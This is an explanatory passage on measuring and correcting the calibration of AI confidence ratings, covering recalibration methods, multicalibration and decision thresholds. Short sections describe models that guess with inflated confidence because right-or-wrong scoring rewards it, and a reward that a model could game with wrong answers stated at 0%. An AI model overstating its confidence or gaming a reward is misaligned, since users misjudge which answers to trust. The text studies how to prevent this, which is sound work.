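Binning always looks perfectly calibrated on the statements used to fit it, because it replaces each rating with the share of those statements in its group that were true. That share partly reflects chance, so it will tend to differ on new statements. With 1,000 labelled statements, this does little harm. With 100, each group has only 20 or 30 statements, and binning on average makes the Brier score worse than no correction. Platt scaling and temperature scaling still help, because they use all 100 statements to estimate one or two numbers.

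The tester should fit the correction on some of the labelled statements and measure the result on others. If labels are scarce, the tester can split the statements into five parts, fit on four, score the fifth, and repeat until each part has been scored. Statements from the same article should stay in the same part, so that the correction isn't tested on statements related to those it was fitted on.

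Guo and colleagues found that a correction method can overfit and make probabilities less accurate. One of their image classifiers chose among 100 kinds of object and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.3%, binning to 2.7% and isotonic regression to 5.0%. A more general version of Platt scaling, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers, raised the ECE to 25.5%, even though they fitted it on 5,000 images.

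The simplest method doesn't always correct probabilities best. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) corrected a model that predicted rain from 145,461 Australian weather records. Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.089 to 0.038, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.008. The pattern was the same for a model that predicted loan repayments. Rain and repayment are yes-or-no questions, like the truth of a statement, so these results may be a better guide than those of Guo and colleagues for someone with thousands of labels. Even in their study, isotonic regression did slightly better than temperature scaling on the one task with only two possible answers.

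### What a correction cannot add

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling (if a is positive) change the ratings but keep their order, so the example AI's AUROC stays at 0.76. The Brier score improves only because the calibration error shrinks. Isotonic regression can turn different ratings into ties, which may change the AUROC a little. Binning can reverse the order of two groups if one group's sample was unrepresentative.

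None of these methods can help a user tell right answers from wrong ones if the AI gives nearly every answer the same rating. In the test on financial documents described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of its answers were right. A correction would change almost all its ratings to something near 83%, which would match its overall accuracy but give a user little idea which answers to check.

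Platt scaling can also change verdicts. With the values fitted to the example, a rating of 50% becomes 46%, and any statement the AI rated between 50% and about 55% switches from "true" to "false".

A correction can add discrimination if it uses more than the rating. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) built one from a language model with only 1 billion parameters. It reads a forecasting question and another model's forecast, then produces a new forecast, so it can correct two 70% ratings differently. They trained it on 7,824 settled questions from Polymarket and the forecasting site Metaculus, using both the outcomes and the spread of human forecasts, which shows how far people agreed. Its forecasts were generally better calibrated and more accurate than those from traditional corrections. It needs only the stated number from the other model, so it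 also works for closed models.

### How scoring encourages guessing

Models trained only to predict text tend to be well calibrated, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Training a model to predict text rewards a good logarithmic score. If raising or lowering a whole set of probabilities by the same factor would improve the score, further training will tend to make that change.

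The problem starts later, when developers improve and select models using tests that count only right answers. Kalai and his colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, compare such a model to a student taking an exam that doesn't penalise mistakes. Suppose the model's best answer has a chance p of being right. Answering earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is better even if p is 1%. A model that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain will therefore score lower on average than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

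Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to put the rule in the question. For a chosen threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with a 70% chance of being right should expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points from answering, so it should say "I don't know". At 80% it should expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of such rules in open models, points out the error.)

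Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the proposal on 4,326 factual questions with four leading models of the time. They made each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring this precaution looked harmful. For example, it reduced Gemini 3 Pro's errors but also lowered its accuracy from 71% to 61%. They then added a line to each question saying that abstaining earned half the credit of a right answer, which creates the same incentive as a 1-point penalty for mistakes. Scored with that penalty, the precaution raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and helped the other three models too. When the credit for abstaining was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the precaution. They would have scored higher by never answering,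 which is clear evidence of overconfidence.

Right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, as a matter of simple arithmetic. It is harder to establish that this is the main reason models still guess, because the experiment changed the scoring of finished models, not their training. The argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it would attach 95% to a guess, because right-or-wrong scoring ignores the percentage.

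### One penalty, one threshold

A model trained with a fixed penalty for wrong answers learns only one confidence threshold for abstaining. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) objects to this training because the developer generally has to retrain the model or choose a different one if the harm from an error changes. A model trained with a penalty of 3 points would suit neither someone collecting ideas for an article, who may want every answer with at least an even chance of being right, nor a pharmacist checking doses, who may want only answers that are more than 99% likely to be right.

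Kalai and his colleagues avoid part of the problem by stating the threshold in each question and testing models at several thresholds. A model that follows the instruction can serve both users. But they concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask real questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adds that a scoring rule only gives the model an incentive, and doesn't ensure that it knows its own chance of being right.

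A stated probability removes the need to choose a threshold in advance, and the penalty rule leads directly to a way of training one. That paper uses an equivalent version of the rule, in which a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and abstaining earns 0. A model that states confidence q should answer at every threshold below q. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, it earns q − q²/2 if it is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both results are exactly half of

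c − (q − c)².

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a training reward equal to correctness minus the squared error used in the Brier score.

### Training with a scoring rule as the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the same reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A right answer at 70% confidence earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, and a wrong one earns −0.49. If an answer's real chance of being right is p, the average reward works out as

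p² − (q − p)².

The second part is zero when the stated confidence q equals p, the model's chance of being right, and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best to state its confidence honestly. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49 if it states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%. The remaining part, p², grows with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

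That second property depends on the scoring rule. If the reward measured only calibration, a model could get a perfect score by giving obviously wrong answers with 0% confidence. Adding a point for correctness prevents this with the Brier penalty, but not with the logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit. Under the logarithmic version, a model that states 50% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a wrong answer with 0% confidence would score zero.

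Damani and his colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They compared the result with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers:

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions' topic: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
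| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets of questions: before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model was wrong 37% of the time, its ECE was 0.37, and its confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that claimed near-certainty every time would get the same figures. The Brier penalty removed most of this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, though, the model's confidence was still off by 21 points on average, so a model trained this way still needs to be tested on the statements that users will submit.

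A separate model trained to grade the ordinary model's answers did nearly as well on familiar questions, with an ECE of 0.07, but its ECE on other questions was 0.24. This method also requires running two models. Prompting helped much less. When the researchers told the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, its ECE on familiar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### When the model never tries a low number

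Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model with this reward and found that its confidence stayed on a few high values. They attribute this to the fact that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. A model that states between 90% and 100% almost every time hardly ever tries 30%, so it gets almost no chance to learn that 30% would have earned a higher reward on a hard question. They show mathematically that training pushes the model towards a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already uses it.

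They first teach the model to use a wider range of numbers by fine-tuning it on graded answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans had already used a form of this technique on GPT-3 in 2022. Dai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kapoor and colleagues as showing that trained confidence estimates outperform stated percentages and simple token probabilities.

Wang and his colleagues have the model answer each question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the share is 40%, so each right answer gets a target of 70% and each wrong one gets 20%. The targets still average 40%, which matches the question's difficulty, but they also teach the model to rate its right answers above its wrong ones. Because 61% of the raw targets were exactly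 0% or 100%, the researchers then select equal numbers of examples for each target. The model learns the confidence from all the examples but the reasoning only from those with right answers, so it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes.

Adding this step before reinforcement learning reduced the ECE on mathematics from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On other kinds of question, the ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18 and the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.71. Four other reward schemes also improved on both measures. Fine-tuning alone worked less well. On the other kinds of question, it reduced the ECE from 0.47 to 0.25, but the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The model gave lower probabilities overall, but they distinguished less well between its correct and incorrect answers.

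### Choosing a remedy

Someone who uses a closed model can't change its training, so recalibration is the main option. Platt scaling is a sensible default for true-or-false statements because it can correct both overconfidence and a general tendency to rate statements too high. With about 100 labelled statements, the correction is only rough. In the example, the 95% margin on *a* would be about ±0.3, so an AI with a fitted value of 0.69 could need almost no correction or twice as much as that value implies. With 1,000 statements, the margin is about ±0.1.

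Someone with fewer than 100 labels may do best to leave the probabilities unchanged and report the measured calibration gap beside them. Isotonic regression becomes a good option with several thousand labels, especially if a smooth curve can't fit the reliability diagram. A single correction for all subjects can still leave probabilities too high in some subjects and too low in others.

If the ratings barely separate true statements from false ones, training with a Brier penalty is the stronger remedy for a developer who controls the model. If the ratings separate them well but are too high, recalibration takes far less work and will probably achieve much the same result on familiar material. A developer can also combine the two, since a trained model may still need a correction on the statements its users submit.

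### When to test again

A correction applies only to one version of a model, used in one way on one kind of statement. In the test on financial documents, for example, a correction fitted to GPT-5.6 Sol would have made the ratings of Claude Fable 5, which was better calibrated, worse. The tester should measure calibration again whenever the developer updates the model, and after any change to the prompt, the reasoning setting or the sources it can search.

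Updating a model doesn't change the labels on a set of statements, so a tester who keeps a private set of 1,000 labelled statements can reuse it for each new version. The tester has the new version rate the statements, fits a new correction to some of the ratings and checks it on the rest. Using the same statements each time also makes versions easier to compare. The tester should replace some of the set regularly, since facts change and statements sent to a company's model may end up in its training data. For open questions, the tester also has to grade each new version's answers.

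The mix of statements can change even if the model doesn't. If only the base rate has changed, the tester can keep a and add to b the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new odds of truth to the old odds. For a calibrated AI whose statements go from 50% true to 20% true, the tester adds ln(0.25/1), or −1.39, which turns a rating of 70% into 37%, as in the earlier calculation.

Between full tests, the tester can track how often the AI gives each rating. This doesn't require knowing which statements are true. If the share of statements rated above 90% jumps from 20% to 35% in a week, either the statements or the model has changed, and the old correction may no longer fit. Accuracy can also fall while the ratings stay the same, so the tester still needs to check a small random sample of new statements regularly.

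## Checking kinds of statement separately

An AI can be calibrated overall but not within each topic. Suppose it rates 100 statements about history and 100 about medicine as 70% likely to be true, and 90 of the history statements and 50 of the medical ones are true. The 70% is right overall, but too low for someone who works only in history and too high for someone who works only in medicine.

### Grouping loss

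If the AI says 70% for every statement, its Brier score is 0.21. If it had said 90% for history and 50% for medicine, its scores would have been 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. The difference of 0.04 is the **grouping loss**, the error that comes from giving one probability to groups with different shares of true statements. It equals the average squared distance between each group's share and the overall share, here (0.2² + 0.2²)/2.

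Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, divide the expected Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

0.21 = 0 + 0.04 + 0.17.

(They count the squared error once for "true" and once for "false", so their figures would be double these.) The irreducible loss is the uncertainty left after using all the available information, so its size depends on what that information includes. A judge who knew everything would rate each statement at 0 or 100%, and by that standard the whole 0.21 is grouping loss. Splitting the statements by topic accounts for only 0.04 of it, and a finer split could account for more.

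Small samples can exaggerate the loss. If a tester splits 20 statements at random into two groups of ten, chance differences between the groups will produce an apparent loss of about 0.011. With 200 statements, the figure is about 0.001. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract an estimate of the loss due to chance.

Recalibration can't remove the loss in the example, because a correction based only on the rating must move history and medicine by the same amount. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that some image classifiers stayed strongly overconfident on one kind of picture and underconfident on another after recalibration. They also trained BART, an early language model, on questions about five topics, then tested it on those topics and five new ones. They found no evidence of grouping loss on the familiar topics but clear evidence on the new ones. Good calibration on familiar subjects is therefore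 weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones.

### Hidden errors in language models

A real case gave almost the same result as the invented one. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) studied confidence scores for Qwen3-8B's answers, which they had already corrected for each topic. Among answers about computer security with a confidence between 70% and 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% were right, which looks like good calibration. But of the answers whose written reasoning covered several plausible options, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the others. The figures imply 87 answers, 34 of them in the weaker group. The sample is small, but a gap of 40 points is far too large to be due to chance alone. The case is probably more extreme than most, since it was chosen as an illustration.

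A broader search suggests that such errors are common but not universal. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for them without choosing the groups of questions in advance. They subtracted the model's confidence from the outcome for each question, then trained a small network to place questions with similar errors close together, and averaged the errors within each neighbourhood. A negative average shows overconfidence and a positive one shows underconfidence. If the network gave each question its own neighbourhood, chance errors would look like patterns, so they penalised small neighbourhoods and measured the results on questions they had held back.

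They applied this to 12 language models on four sets of questions. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the smooth calibration error in the worse of the two regions (overconfident or underconfident) was at least six points higher than the overall figure. That region contained 41% of the test questions on average. In several model families, the larger models had more uneven calibration than the smaller ones. All 12 were base models, which have had no post-training, so the figures may differ for chatbots.

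Calibration can also depend on the language of a statement. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports severe errors at moderate confidence in German, Hindi and Chinese. Most of the models' confidence was between 70% and 90%, though, so the results for moderate confidence may rest on few answers. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) offers a partial explanation. In English, a model's internal confidence signal is best calibrated at the last layer, but in nearly all other languages it is better calibrated somewhat earlier. Training dominated by English may have shaped the last layer to suit English. A tester who checks an AI in English should therefore not assume that its 70% is equally well calibrated in Hindi.

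### Every statement belongs to many groups

Testing each topic separately solves the problem only for groups defined by topic, and a statement also belongs to other groups. A statement about a child's dose of a drug is about medicine, but it also contains a number, concerns children, and may come from a leaflet or a rumour. Philosophers use the term **reference-class problem** for the difficulty of choosing which group should count.

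Checking each property on its own isn't enough. Suppose an AI rates 400 statements at 70%:

| | With a number | Without a number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50 of 100 true | 90 of 100 true | 70% |
| Other topics | 90 of 100 true | 50 of 100 true | 70% |
| Total | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The AI is calibrated on medical statements as a whole, on other topics, on statements with numbers and on statements without them. But only half of its medical statements with numbers, including those about drug doses, are true.

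No finite test can cover every combination. Twenty yes-or-no properties define more than a million combinations, so a test with 10,000 statements would leave at least 99% of them empty. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, point out that calibration in every possible subgroup would essentially require perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample. They require calibration only in groups that someone could pick out from the available information. That excludes groups known only in hindsight, such as the false statements in the earlier example or the days that turn out dry after an 80% forecast of rain.

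### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call their requirement **multicalibration**. A tester chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap, and requires that

P(true | stated probability = p, statement in group g) ≈ p, for every p and every group g.

The procedure for achieving it is simple:

1. For each group and each probability level, compare the stated probability with the share of statements that are true.
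2. Find a group and level where the gap is larger than the tester will tolerate.
3. Shift those predictions by the size of the gap.
4. Repeat until no such gap remains.

The repetition is necessary because a shift that corrects one group can miscalibrate another. Suppose an AI rates 300 statements at 70%, and the tester's two groups are "medical" and "contains a number". The 300 consist of 100 medical statements without numbers (80 true), 100 medical statements with numbers (40 true) and 100 non-medical statements with numbers (60 true).

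| Step | Medical, no number | Medical, with number | Other, with number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.250 |
| Shift "number" at 70% down to 50% | 70% | 50% | 50% | 0.223 |
| Shift "medical" at 50% down to 40% | 70% | 40% | 50% | 0.220 |
| Shift "medical" at 70% up to 80% | 80% | 40% | 50% | 0.217 |
| Shift "number" at 50% up to 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0.213 |

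After the first shift, the statements with numbers are calibrated at 50%, because 100 of the 200 are true. The second shift changes the probability of the medical ones and leaves the rest at 50%. But 60% of the rest are true, so the last step has to correct them. Here the procedure ends with the right probability for each combination, but it doesn't always. In the table of 400 statements, it would find no gap in any of the four single groups and would stop at once. A tester who cares about medical statements with numbers has to make them a separate group.

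The procedure must stop because every shift lowers the Brier score by the share of statements it moves times the square of the gap. The first shift moved two-thirds of the statements by 20 points, which lowered the score by 2/3 × 0.04, or about 0.027. Suppose the tester corrects only gaps of at least 10 points that affect at least 5% of the statements. Each shift then lowers the score by at least 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. A score that starts at 0.25 can't fall below zero, so there can be at most 500 shifts. Because every correction made with exact shares also improves the average score, multicalibration doesn't sacrifice overall accuracy to help particular groups.

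A real tester has to estimate the shares from labelled statements. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the number needed grows no faster than

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5),

where α is the tolerated gap and γ is the share of the collection in the smallest group. Going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles this limit. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by about 2.8, and halving the tolerated gap multiplies it by about 45. The formula omits a constant factor, so it shows how the need for data grows but not how many statements a particular test requires.

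As calculated earlier, it takes about 100 labelled statements to estimate how many of those rated 70% are true, with a margin of nine points. If a group makes up 5% of the collection and the AI gives a tenth of the group's statements a 70% rating, a random sample would need 100/(0.05 × 0.1), or 20,000 labelled statements, to include about 100 of them. Having the AI rate a large pool first, then labelling only the statements needed, reduces the labelling work.

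### Results on language models

In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models. They tested four small models on six sets of questions, using the probability of the word "True" as the starting confidence. They grouped the questions either by clustering similar ones or by having the model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it was about mathematics.

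On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the average Brier score was 0.305 before any correction. A single correction for all questions, similar to Platt scaling, reduced it to 0.228. The original multicalibration procedure reduced it only to 0.252. That procedure can overfit, because it keeps correcting ever smaller sets of answers, whose observed shares of correct answers are partly due to chance. The researchers therefore changed it to correct wider ranges of probability at once, and to stop when the score on separate validation data stopped improving. This version reached 0.225, slightly better than the single correction.

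Within subjects, too, most of the benefit for these models came from recalibrating at all, and correcting groups separately added little. In law, the improved procedure reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from about 36 points to 9, and the single correction reduced it to 10. In religion, the improved procedure left a gap of about 25 points, while simple binning left 18.

Fedorova and colleagues found larger gains by choosing more informative groups. They used another language model to label features of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, took back an earlier claim or checked a step independently. They then corrected the confidence scores by topic, by these features, or by both. The table gives Brier scores on new questions. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and the last two sets contain short-answer trivia questions.

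| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Correcting by both topic and reasoning reduced the score by 18–26% compared with a single correction. Correcting by reasoning alone also improved calibration within topics, even though it didn't use topic information. The researchers plotted Qwen3-8B's most confident answers in six subjects. In all six, the single correction left confidence too high when the model's reasoning expressed uncertainty. Testers can use this warning sign only where they can read the reasoning, and these results come from one small model.

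Adding groups doesn't always help. Fedorova and colleagues construct a case in which an extra group makes the procedure merge predictions it should have kept apart, which worsens the final score. Any new set of groups therefore needs a test on fresh statements, like any other correction.

### When the mix of statements changes

Detommaso and colleagues caution that the guarantees of multicalibration apply only to statements like those in the calibration set. Whether the guarantees still hold when the statements change depends on what has changed. Suppose the AI in the opening example starts to receive 20% history and 80% medicine instead of equal numbers. The share of its 70% statements that are true falls from 70% to 58% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50%). The AI is now overconfident by 12 points, though it judges each statement exactly as before.

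An AI calibrated within each topic would have said 90% for history and 50% for medicine, and both numbers would still be right. The main practical advantage of multicalibration is that it protects users against changes in how often each group comes up, provided the tester included those groups.

Checking each kind of statement separately does not protect against changes in the statements within a group. An AI calibrated on medical claims from textbooks may later be given medical claims from social media, where fewer are true. Its ratings will then be too high. In the earlier example, a fall in the base rate from 50% to 20% meant that only 37% of the "70%" statements were true.

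A tester who knows the new base rate can correct for this by adjusting the log-odds, as described in the previous section. But the same correction makes the ratings less accurate if the base rate has changed only because the mix of topics has. In the history and medicine example, the base rate drops from 70% to 58%, and adjusting for that would turn correct ratings of 90% and 50% into 84% and 37%. The tester should therefore check, before adjusting, whether the share of true statements has changed within each topic or only overall.

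### How people choose which statements to check

Users rarely ask an AI about a random selection of statements, and the way they choose can make its probabilities too high or too low for the statements they ask about. Users, like testers, can safely choose statements by the AI's own rating. Choosing statements they doubt distorts the results in the same way as testing only the statements readers complain about. Suppose a calibrated AI rates 1,000 statements at 70%, and readers doubt 150 of the 300 false ones and 100 of the 700 true ones. Only 40% of the doubted statements are true, so the AI's 70% is far too high for a reader who consults it only about claims they doubt.

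Ratings stay calibrated for the statements a user chooses exactly when, among statements with the same rating, the choice is unrelated to whether they are true. A user can safely choose only medical statements if the AI is calibrated within medicine, even if medical statements are false more often than others. Choosing the statements that readers doubt makes the ratings unreliable because the readers' doubt contains information that the AI's rating leaves out. One remedy is to also group statements by the person's own confidence and calibrate the AI within those groups.

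Choosing between calibrated ratings can also produce uncalibrated ones. Suppose two AIs are both calibrated and someone always uses the higher of their two ratings. Each AI's average rating equals the share of statements that are true, so if the AIs disagree on any statement, the selected ratings will be too high on average.

### A calibrated forecaster that knows nothing

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes without knowing anything about the subject. The forecaster only has to see each outcome before making the next forecast, and choose some forecasts at random.

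The randomness keeps an opponent from predicting the exact rating and choosing a statement that makes it wrong. If the forecaster followed a fixed rule, an opponent who knew the rule could make every rating wrong by supplying a false statement whenever the next rating was going to be 50% or more, and a true one otherwise.

One such method uses a fixed set of ratings, such as 0%, 10% and 20%, and records how each has performed. Suppose that of 100 statements rated at 60%, 64 were true, and of 100 rated at 70%, 66 were true. The lower rating has been too low and the higher one too high by the same amount. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between them for the next statement, without reading it. A true statement makes the record worse if the coin chose 60% and better if it chose 70%, and a false statement does the reverse. On average these effects nearly cancel, so no sequence of statements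 can keep pushing the records away from calibration. If the past errors are unequal, the forecaster adjusts the odds of the toss. There is always a suitable rating or pair of neighbouring ratings, because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low. The final calibration is as fine as the spacing between the ratings.

Good calibration over a long run with feedback is therefore not evidence that a forecaster knows anything about what it is judging. On an ordinary collection of statements in random order, this forecaster's ratings would settle near the base rate and be no more informative than giving the base rate every time.

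The trick fails if the forecaster doesn't learn the outcomes until the end, because it then has no record to correct. Comparing its Brier score with the score from always stating the base rate would usually reveal the trick too.

Testing calibration within groups is more demanding but not conclusive. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that a randomising forecaster with feedback can become calibrated within many groups at once, as long as it can tell which groups each case belongs to. In the example, it would learn to say about 90% for history and 50% for medicine. Those ratings are useful, but they reflect only the topic. A tester can check whether an AI can judge the statements themselves by calculating the AUROC separately within each topic. A forecaster that knows only the topic will score about 0.5, because it has no basis for rating true medical statements higher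 than false ones.

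## Turning a probability into a decision

The probability needed to justify acting on a statement depends on what someone gains if it is true and loses if it is false, so 70% can be more than enough for one use but far too low for another.

### The decision threshold

Suppose a user gains B by acting on a true statement, loses L by acting on a false one, and gets nothing either way by doing nothing. If the statement has a probability p of being true, the average result of acting is

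pB − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero only if

p > L/(B + L).

The right-hand side is the **decision threshold**. It depends only on the ratio of L to B, so a user who can't put a number on either only has to judge how many times larger the loss from a mistake is than the benefit of a success. If doing nothing has consequences, B and L are the benefit and loss compared with doing nothing. For a warning about a gas leak, B includes avoiding an explosion, so the threshold is very low. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for wrong answers, which is the same rule with B set to 1 and a threshold of t.

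With some invented stakes, a calibrated 70% leads to very different results:

| Use of a statement rated 70% | B | L | Threshold | Average result of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following up a lead for an article | 4 | 1 | 20% | +2.5 |
| Betting on it at even odds | 1 | 1 | 50% | +0.4 |
| Printing it in a newspaper | 1 | 9 | 90% | −2.0 |
| Changing a patient's dose | 1 | 99 | 99% | −29.0 |

An AI that reports everything above 50% as "true" omits the information these users need. For example, a user with B = 3 and L = 17 has a threshold of 17/20, or 85%. A calibrated AI rates 100 statements at 60%, 100 at 75% and 100 at 95%. If it reports these probabilities, the user acts only on the statements rated at 95% and gains 95 × 3 − 5 × 17 = 200. If it calls all 300 "true", the user can know at best that 230 of them (77%) are true. Acting on all of them would lose 500, so the user does best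 to act on none and gains nothing. For the journalist following up leads, statements rated at 30% are worth pursuing, but the AI would report them as "false".

### Paying to check

Often the user can also pay a cost C to find out whether the statement is true, and then act only if it is. The average result is pB − C. Checking beats doing nothing if pB is more than C, and beats acting unchecked if (1 − p)L is more than C, so it is the best option when

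C/B < p < 1 − C/L.

For the user with B = 3 and L = 17, a check that costs 1 is worth paying for between 33% and 94%.

| Probability | Do nothing | Act unchecked | Check first | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | −11.0 | −0.1 | Do nothing |
| 70% | 0 | −3.0 | +1.1 | Check |
| 90% | 0 | +1.0 | +1.7 | Check |
| 96% | 0 | +2.2 | +1.9 | Act |

At 90%, the user would gain by acting at once but would gain more by checking first. A check is worth most at the decision threshold, where acting and doing nothing have the same expected value. Its value there is BL/(B + L), which is 2.55 for this user. If a check costs more than that, the user should never check. Someone who has time for only a few checks should start with the statements for which the smaller of pB and (1 − p)L is largest.

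Real checks can miss false statements. If this one passes a tenth of them, the average result at 70% drops from 1.1 to about 0.6, which is still better than doing nothing.

### What miscalibration costs

The user with the 85% threshold expects to gain 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 17 = 1 from each statement rated at 90%. If only 80% of those statements are true, the average result is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 17 = −1. This is the case for the AI in the 1,000-statement example, so on its 200 statements rated at 90% the user would expect to gain 200 but would actually lose 200. Recalibration would lower those ratings to 80%, which is below the threshold, so the user would not act on them.

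The same AI's 70% statements were true only 60% of the time. That error is just as large but causes this user no loss, because 70% and 60% are both below the 85% threshold. For a user with B = 7 and L = 13, the threshold is 65%, so the error at 70% turns an expected gain of 1 per statement into an average loss of 1. The error at 90% doesn't change what this user should do, because 80% is still above 65%, but the average gain per statement is 3 instead of the expected 5.

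Underconfidence can do as much harm. If an AI assigns a probability of 80% to statements that are true 90% of the time, the first user passes up a gain of 1 on each.

A wrong rating therefore leads to a worse choice only if the threshold lies between the stated probability and the real share. When it does, the user's average loss per statement is (B + L) times the distance from the real share to the threshold. That distance can't exceed the calibration gap, so a user's average loss across all statements can't exceed (B + L) × ECE. For the example AI and the first user, this limit is 20 × 0.07 = 1.4 per statement, but the actual loss is 200/1,000 = 0.2, so the ECE is a poor estimate of the harm.

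### What calibration guarantees

Someone who knows only the AI's number can't tell apart two statements rated at 70%, so they can only choose what to do at each rating. If the AI is calibrated, the average result of acting at p is pB − (1 − p)L, so applying the threshold is the best they can do, whatever the stakes. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) state this in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* for any payoffs that favour the right decision over the wrong one. The result holds only for users who rely on the number alone. Users with other information may do better by departing from the threshold, and real users often don't follow it.

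The guarantee also requires a user's stakes to be unrelated to which statements are false. Suppose 90% of all the statements an AI rates at 90% are true, but only 80% of the drug doses it rates at 90% are correct. A user who stands to lose most on drug doses can follow the rule and still lose overall. That user needs an AI that is calibrated on drug doses specifically.

An AI that always states the base rate of 47% is also calibrated, but the user with the 85% threshold would never act on its ratings and so would never gain from them.

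### Measuring calibration by what users lose

A tester who knows a user's B and L can measure the harm directly. The tester applies the threshold to the test statements, adds up the gains and losses, and compares the total with what the user would have earned from recalibrated ratings. But many AIs serve users whose stakes the developer doesn't know, so researchers have looked for measures that cover many users at once.

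*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines **decision calibration** for a chosen set of users. A predictor has it if the average loss each user would calculate from the stated probabilities equals the average loss they actually suffer, both under their own decision rule and under the other users' rules. Nobody in the set would then do better with another member's rule, and everyone could predict their average loss in advance. The example AI fails this test for the user with the 85% threshold, who calculates a gain of 200 but loses 200. If the 70% rating were the only one that was wrong, the AI would pass for that user. Zhao, Kim and colleagues caution that the equality holds on average and guarantees nothing about a single decision.

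The measure is meant for questions with many possible answers, such as which disease a skin lesion shows. For these questions, the data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of answers. Less data is needed if the measure considers only users who choose among a limited number of actions, but *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that the computation can remain impractical even with two actions. For true-or-false statements, ordinary calibration is already enough for every user.

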